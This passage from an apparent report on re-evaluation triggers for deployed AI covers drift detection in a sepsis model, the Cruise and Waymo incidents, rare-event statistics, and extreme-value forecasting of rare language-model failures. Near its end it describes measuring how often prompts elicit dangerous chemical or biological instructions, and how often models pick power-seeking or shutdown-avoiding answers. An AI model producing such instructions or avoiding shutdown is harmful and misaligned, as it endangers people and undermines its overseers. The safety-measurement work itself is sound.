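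Their weekly figures show that 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert each day in the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case. The share rose to 11% the next week, 15% the week after, and then 21%. A hospital that investigated any week above 10% would have had an alarm one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. A monitor that counted total alerts would have been slower, because the number of patients was falling and the total stayed in its usual range for another week. But the 10% limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and the figures combine 24 hospitals. A single hospital's numbers would vary more and might cause false alarms.

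### Cruise in October 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in California was hard to overlook. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise met the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play all of it but had probably failed because of a poor internet connection, and that they hadn't described the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days later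 and 22 days after the crash. NHTSA had opened an investigation the week before, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November.

Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

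The crash triggered a report as intended, but the regulators depended on the company to tell them what had happened. The penalties came about a year later, too late to speed up the DMV's decision in October 2023, though they may encourage other companies to file complete reports.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's illegal passing of school buses was harder for regulators to detect because the cars didn't hit anyone. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while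 the stop arm was still out.

| Date | Days since first known event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 0 | A Waymo car slows for a school bus, then drives on too early |
| 17 October 2025 | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | 38 | Waymo decides to release a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | 56 | The last affected car receives the fix |
| 2 December 2025 | 71 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
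| 10 December 2025 | 79 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | 112 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | 410 | NHTSA starts to examine whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA learned from the press that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. An Atlanta television station had shown a video of it, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists that media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The standing order on crash reports didn't apply because there had been no crash. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

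Waymo's monitoring had recorded the first event on the day it happened. In October, its engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. This was in effect a statistical trigger, and it led to a fix before the recall. But the company's Safety Board still decided whether to recall the software, and it considered, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A regulator might have chosen a stricter standard than human driving, especially for a fault that one software update could remove.

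NHTSA also emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. It asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times the district requested and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend its service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall required no further repairs, because every affected car already had the new software.

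The incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes one on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A retest of the driving software alone could have missed this failure, because the wrong answer came from a person.

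The rules worked much faster after a collision. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo's software fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo reports that its cars have received no citations for school bus violations since March. The query could lead to a demand for another recall, but opening it doesn't establish that the fix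 failed.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell from this whether the fix helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was much longer. If cars passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three. The best denominator would be the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which Waymo could estimate from its own logs.

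In two later recalls, Waymo limited the conditions in which its cars could drive before it had a complete repair. After problems in construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the causes, and it decided on a recall on 8 June 2026, according to its report to NHTSA. In the other case, its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent remedy, and all the affected cars had this interim update by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

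### Statistical and regulatory triggers compared

The table compares two kinds of statistical test with the two main regulatory triggers.

| | Test on inputs | Test on labelled errors | Reported harm | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Inputs differ from the reference data by more than chance would explain | Evidence that the error rate exceeds the tolerance | An injury, crash or malfunction that the rules cover | A new version, new intended use or wider operating limits |
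| Who notices | Whoever runs the test, usually the manufacturer or user | Whoever has the correct answers | Patients, clinicians, road users, police or the press | The manufacturer |
| Typical delay | Dozens to thousands of inputs | Hundreds to thousands of labels, plus the wait for outcomes | Days after an obvious crash; weeks or months for a pattern without one | None if the manufacturer assesses the change before release |
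| False alarms | The user sets the rate for unchanged data, but harmless shifts also set it off | The user can limit the rate in advance | Occur, for example after user mistakes; rate unknown | Harmless changes can require a submission; rate unknown |
| Missed cases | Concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged | Small losses, and losses among cases without labels | Harm that nobody recognises, reports or has to report | Any decline while the product stays the same |
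| What must follow | Nothing, unless a plan, contract or law requires it | Nothing, unless a plan, contract or law requires it | A report by a deadline, and sometimes an investigation or recall | A new submission or approval if the change is significant enough |

Reports are useful because they describe something that has already gone wrong. After the Cruise crash, the company had a legal duty to report and the DMV had the power to stop its cars, without anyone having to agree on a tolerance or a significance level. Reports can also reveal failures outside the model, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin. The camera images in that case may have looked like those of any other stopped school bus, so a test for unusual images would probably not have raised an alarm.

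Statistical tests can prompt action before anyone gets hurt, and researchers can measure how reliable the tests are. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a drift monitor for a sepsis model on real patients from two hospitals. The monitor ran a corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 34 features. With at least 500 patients per batch, it detected every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on those from the first. They drew 100 batches from each hospital at each size, so a false alarm rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with this result, even if the batches were independent. The monitor detects covariate shift but doesn't show whether the sepsis model performs worse.

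Afdideh and colleagues also attach fixed consequences to such tests. Each time a manufacturer retrains its model, their system approves the new version, approves it conditionally, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm warns that the version already in use may be unsafe. When data from the second hospital arrived, the new version's sensitivity rose from 0.753 to 0.809, but the system approved it only conditionally because of the drift. In another trial, sensitivity fell to 0.702, which was above the absolute minimum but too far below the original 0.723, so the system sent the new version to clinicians for review.

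These rules bind a company only if it adopts them or a regulator makes them part of an authorised plan. Afdideh and colleagues chose their thresholds for illustration and created several of the shifts themselves, so their results don't show that the same limits would work in a hospital. The manufacturer would usually run the tests. Koch and colleagues expect this for their retinal image monitor under EU rules because the manufacturer has the technical knowledge, although it would also have to pay for any re-evaluation.

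Requiring companies to report every time a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold would combine the two approaches. Under that rule, if Waymo had used such an indicator for traffic violations, it would have had to tell NHTSA about the rise in cars illegally passing buses that its engineers found in October 2025. The agency could then have asked how many buses the cars had encountered.

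### Rates that nobody has measured

None of these studies gives a detection rate for a regulatory trigger, because none has an independent list of the harmful shifts that should have set it off. Counts of recalls and reports include only the problems that somebody found. The false alarm rate is also unknown, since a report that turns out to be about a user's mistake often stays in the same category as a real malfunction. To estimate these rates for product changes, researchers would need to read the files in which manufacturers explain why a change did not require a new submission, then test a sample of those changes themselves.

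School bus cameras offer an unusual chance to measure how often incidents are detected. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that record drivers who pass while its stop arms are out. If the district gave researchers all such recordings of Waymo cars, they could check how many of the incidents Waymo's own monitoring had found and how many had reached NHTSA. Researchers could do a similar check in hospitals that regularly label a random sample of cases. Whenever the sample revealed a harmful shift, they could search for an adverse event report about it and count how often there was none.

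## Rare events

A random sample of 400 cases has only a 4% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Regular labelling can reveal that a model has become generally worse, but it is almost useless for detecting failures this rare, even fatal ones. A monitor can detect an unusual input without knowing the right answer, but a test on a whole batch may miss it because the result is averaged over all the inputs. Unusual inputs and rare failures overlap only partly, since a model may read an unusual X-ray correctly and miss a tumour in one that looks like thousands of others.

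### How a batch average hides unusual inputs

In the earlier example of a latent density test with 512 dimensions, ordinary inputs have an average squared distance of 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The mean of 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 3.2. Suppose 1% of inputs now have a squared distance of 800, perhaps because a few patients have a new kind of implant. The expected batch mean rises by

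0.01 × (800 − 512) ≈ 2.9,

which is less than one standard deviation. A batch with exactly one such image exceeds the alarm threshold of 517 only about 23% of the time. Yet the image itself is nine standard deviations above the average, and an ordinary image would practically never score that high.

Larger batches make unusual images easier to detect if their share stays the same. The mean of 10,000 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a rise of 2.9 would be obvious. But a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 100 days to collect 10,000 X-rays. If only one image in 10,000 is unusual, the mean of this larger batch rises by just 0.03.

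Preventing alarms about trivial shifts can make rare events even harder to detect. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a manual page for a data-checking toolkit, describes a batch test that counts at most 75 cases, however large the batch is. The cap keeps huge batches from triggering alarms about tiny differences, but it also means the mean must move by about 0.2 standard deviations before the test fires. In the example, the unusual images move it by only 0.09, so collecting more images would never reveal them.

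### Single-input scores, tail tests and subgroups

The simplest remedy is to score each input separately. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day, and ten of them have a squared distance of 800. With a threshold of 565, the monitor flags all ten, plus about 50 ordinary images. Raising the threshold to 660 reduces the false alarms to about one every 100 days, and the monitor still flags the ten. But it would miss an unusual image with a squared distance of 600.

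A hospital that wants one alarm per batch can use the largest distance in the batch instead of the mean. For 100 images and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is about 624. The table gives approximate detection rates for both tests.

| Change in a batch of 100 images | Test on the mean | Test on the largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| One image has a squared distance of 800 | 23% | Almost 100% |
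| A new scanner doubles the variance in ten dimensions of every image | 92% | 15% |

Neither test can replace the other. A hospital can run both, but it has to give each a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

Another option is a statistic that gives more weight to the tails of the distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak here because it uses only the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 1% of inputs move into the far tail, the gap is about 0.01. A gap of that size is significant at the 5% level only if the reference set and the new set each contain about 37,000 inputs. The Anderson–Darling test adds up the squared gaps along the whole curve and divides each by

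F(1 − F),

where F is the share of reference inputs below that point. This is 0.25 at the median and 0.0099 at the 99th percentile, so a gap in the tail counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap in the middle. DataEval recommends this test for rare events, but warns that it may react to noise in the tail that doesn't affect the model's performance.

Hospitals can also test subgroups separately. If all the unusual images come from one of 20 equally busy wards, they make up a fifth of that ward's images. The mean of 100 images from that ward rises by about 58, which any test would detect. However, each of the 20 tests needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, and the hospital has to wait 20 times as long to collect 100 images from each ward. If the unusual images come from all the wards equally, testing each ward separately doesn't make them easier to detect.

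### The rule of three

To count failures on inputs that look ordinary, somebody has to check the model's answers, and most of the answers will be correct.

Suppose a model fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

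For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If an event never occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A supplier whose model made no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 test cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model makes them in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. If doctors then use the model on a million patients, it could still make almost 1,000 dangerous mistakes.

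After the data shifts, the count of failure-free cases restarts from zero, unless the supplier can show that the shift doesn't affect this kind of failure.

### Why detecting a doubling takes 80,000 cases

A trigger for lost performance has to detect a change in the failure rate. If the rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the approximate number of labelled cases needed is

n = [(1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

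The 1.645 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a detection rate of 80%. For a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two,

n = [(1.645 × 0.01 + 0.842 × 0.01414) / 0.0001]² ≈ 80,000.

In that many cases, the supplier expects eight failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because failures come in whole numbers. An alarm at 14 failures has a false alarm rate of 3.4% and a detection rate of 73%, while an alarm at 13 has rates of 6.4% and 81%.

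A radiologist who labels 50 random X-rays a week would need about 31 years to label 80,000. If 200 hospitals did the same and pooled their results, they would finish in eight weeks. But pooling helps this much only if the failure rate has doubled everywhere. A problem at one hospital would not show up in the pooled results.

Labelling suspicious cases first reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose an error estimator like the one described earlier flags 1% of cases, and these include 80% of the failures. The failure rate among flagged cases is then 0.8%, and detecting a doubling takes only about 1,000 labels. The hospital still needs about 100,000 cases to obtain 1,000 flagged ones, so detection is no faster. The method also fails if the estimator doesn't recognise the new failures.

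### Driverless mileage in 2026

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

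A road test of self-driving cars needs the fewest miles to demonstrate safety if nobody dies during it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer. They concluded that test drives alone can't establish safety before the cars go on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo has reached the lower figure of 275 million miles in ordinary service. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at more than 220 million three months earlier. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

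This doesn't prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes, but it doesn't report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. The human figure is also an average over all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five areas with little snow.

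Frequent outcomes are much easier to compare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. Even serious crashes are frequent enough to show a very large difference. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58.

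Detecting that the cars have become worse is harder than showing that they are better than people. Detecting a doubling of any low failure rate takes as many cases as would normally produce about eight failures. The table applies this to Waymo's figures.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 12 million | 3 weeks |
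| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 28 million | 7 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 720 million | 3.6 years |

Waymo will have replaced its software many times in 3.6 years. A release that has been on the whole fleet for two months has driven about 33 million miles. If nobody has died, the rule of three only shows that its death rate is below nine per 100 million miles, about eight times the human average. Waymo usually combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them reduces statistical power. The good record of earlier releases could therefore hide a dangerous new one.

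### One death as a trigger

Regulators avoid the counting problem by making a single death or serious injury enough to require a report, within the deadlines described earlier.

As a test for a higher rate, this trigger performs badly. At its current rate, Waymo's fleet would have an average of 0.55 serious crashes a quarter. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.55) ≈ 42%,

even if nothing has changed. If the rate doubles, the chance rises only to 67%. A fleet ten times as large would have at least one such crash in almost every quarter, however safe its cars were.

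A single event is also weak evidence of the underlying rate. If a fleet has one death in 100 million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet could be about 40 times safer than the human average or five times as dangerous.

Some of these reports don't involve a mistake by the model. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online incident registry, quotes a report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A human driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped. Waymo had to report the crash because an ambulance took the cyclist to hospital. The following month, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*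 (2026).

The best argument for single-event triggers is that one case can be enough to show investigators how an event happened. One sudden drop by an Airbus revealed a weakness that thousands of other aircraft shared, and EASA didn't need to know how often it occurred. An irrelevant report only creates some paperwork for a company. Automatically suspending a fleet after any death would be far more disruptive, so the high false alarm rate would matter much more.

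The main disadvantage of re-evaluating in response to incidents is that someone has to be hurt first. If a fault causes one death per 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would drive for six months on average before the first death. Regulators can sometimes act earlier, as NHTSA did in the school bus case.

### Sequential tests in vaccine safety

Vaccine safety researchers also look for very rare harms, but they can combine the health records of millions of people. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention works with health maintenance organisations. Since 2005 the Datalink has used rapid cycle analysis, which every week or so compares the number of new cases of an illness with the number expected.

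A common method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. If researchers expect μ cases by a certain date and observe c, they calculate

LLR = c · ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) if c > μ, and 0 otherwise.

This log likelihood ratio measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the expected rate does. The researchers declare a signal as soon as the ratio exceeds a critical value. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, they calculate that value in advance from the number of planned checks, the expected sample sizes and the false alarm rate they will accept.

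Suppose researchers expect four seizures and the critical value for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is 3.5. Ten seizures give an LLR of 3.2, which is too low for a signal, but 11 give 4.1, which is high enough. A single test at the 5% level would signal at nine. The sequential test needs two more cases because it allows researchers to check every week.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a trial of the method by Brown and colleagues on six years of data from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known risks of four of five drugs and raised no alarm about two negative control drugs. Two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

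The test assumes that the expected number is right. When the Datalink's developers tried sequential testing on two whooping cough vaccines, the older one seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* links this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which probably arose because the sites had become better at collecting data.

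Researchers have ways to reduce such errors. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, they first estimated how common each illness normally was, then tested every month and ran further analyses after any signal. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) studied a risk-adjusted sequential test, which adjusts the expected number of events for how ill the patients are. This adjustment would help to distinguish a worse model from a sicker population. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most of these methods assume that data used in an earlier test will stay the same. That assumption can fail, for example when a clinic corrects a diagnosis weeks later.

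An AI supplier could check for rare errors with MaxSPRT, a sequential test used to track vaccine safety, taking the error rate from its original evaluation as the baseline. Doctors record a seizure after vaccination whether or not they suspect the vaccine. But nobody routinely records that a model missed a tumour, so the supplier would first need a system that links the model's answers to later diagnoses at many hospitals.

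### Counting near misses

Companies can also count events that are more common than the harm itself. Traffic engineers often use time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other. A car ten metres behind another and closing at five metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. A company might count every case below 1.5 seconds.

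If a fleet has 1,000 near misses a month, a one-month test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of detecting a 10% rise. The company can then investigate before anyone is hurt. But near misses measure danger reliably only if the ratio of near misses to crashes stays about the same.

Waymo's crash data give reason to doubt that serious crashes are a fixed share of all injury crashes. Among human drivers in Waymo's comparison, about 6% of injury crashes were serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. Waymo's advantage also differs between types of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Someone who judged the cars only by rear-end crashes would have underestimated their advantage at intersections. The error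 could go the other way if minor crashes fell after a software update while serious ones rose.

A company can partly avoid this problem by counting near misses that are closely related to the harm. For example, a count of illegal passes of stopped school buses is a better warning of a collision with a child than a count of all hard braking. It still won't warn of a collision with a child the car never detected.

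### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value methods use how severe the near misses are, as well as how many there are. Suppose a fleet records how closely its cars pass cyclists over a million miles:

- within 1 metre: 1,000 times
- within 0.8 metres: 300 times
- within 0.6 metres: 90 times

Each 20 centimetres closer reduces the count to 30% of the previous one. If that pattern continues for three more steps, the distance reaches zero about

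90 × 0.3³ ≈ 2.4 times,

so the estimate is 2.4 collisions per million miles, although the fleet may not have had one yet. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect regular patterns like this in the tails of many distributions, though the curve may bend instead of falling by the same factor each time.

Songchitruksa and Tarko used this approach in 2006 to estimate right-angle crashes at intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there, and found a promising relationship between their estimates and the crash records. Their method does not require a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes.

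Estimating collisions from close passes assumes that the count falls by the same proportion at each step toward a crash, and small errors in that proportion grow with each step. If each step reduced the count to 35% instead of 30%, the estimate would be 3.9 collisions, and at 25% it would be 1.4. The method also assumes that collisions and close passes have the same causes. A car that misjudges distances will produce many near misses before it hits anyone, but one that occasionally fails to see a cyclist may have very few before a crash.

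### Forecasting rare failures of language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a normal evaluation. A developer may test a language model on 1,000 prompts, while its users send billions. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so one harmless answer doesn't prove that the prompt is safe. The paper therefore estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

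They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

which can be converted back into a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts. If p is the probability that the worst prompt produces dangerous instructions, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a 25% drop. If it drops by another 25% with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 produces dangerous instructions about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

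Many harmless-looking prompts can also add up to a large risk. The chance of at least one failure when a model answers n prompts once each is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the total is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

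Researchers have forecast whether a business customer's instructions would lead a model to choose multiple-choice answers that involve seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts had an average error of five percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. A model's answer to such a question may differ from what it would do in a real task.

The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation, which is still far fewer than a popular model receives. Each forecast also relies on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

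Jones and colleagues suggest using the method during deployment to predict how much longer a model can run at low risk. Developers could use this prediction to trigger re-evaluation based on use instead of time. In the example above, the worst prompt reaches a 1% chance of success at about 26,000 prompts, so a developer with a 1% limit would have to re-evaluate the model or add safeguards before then. But the forecast assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contained. If attackers find a better technique after 5,000 prompts, the 26,000 figure no longer applies, and the developer needs a different trigger to detect the change.
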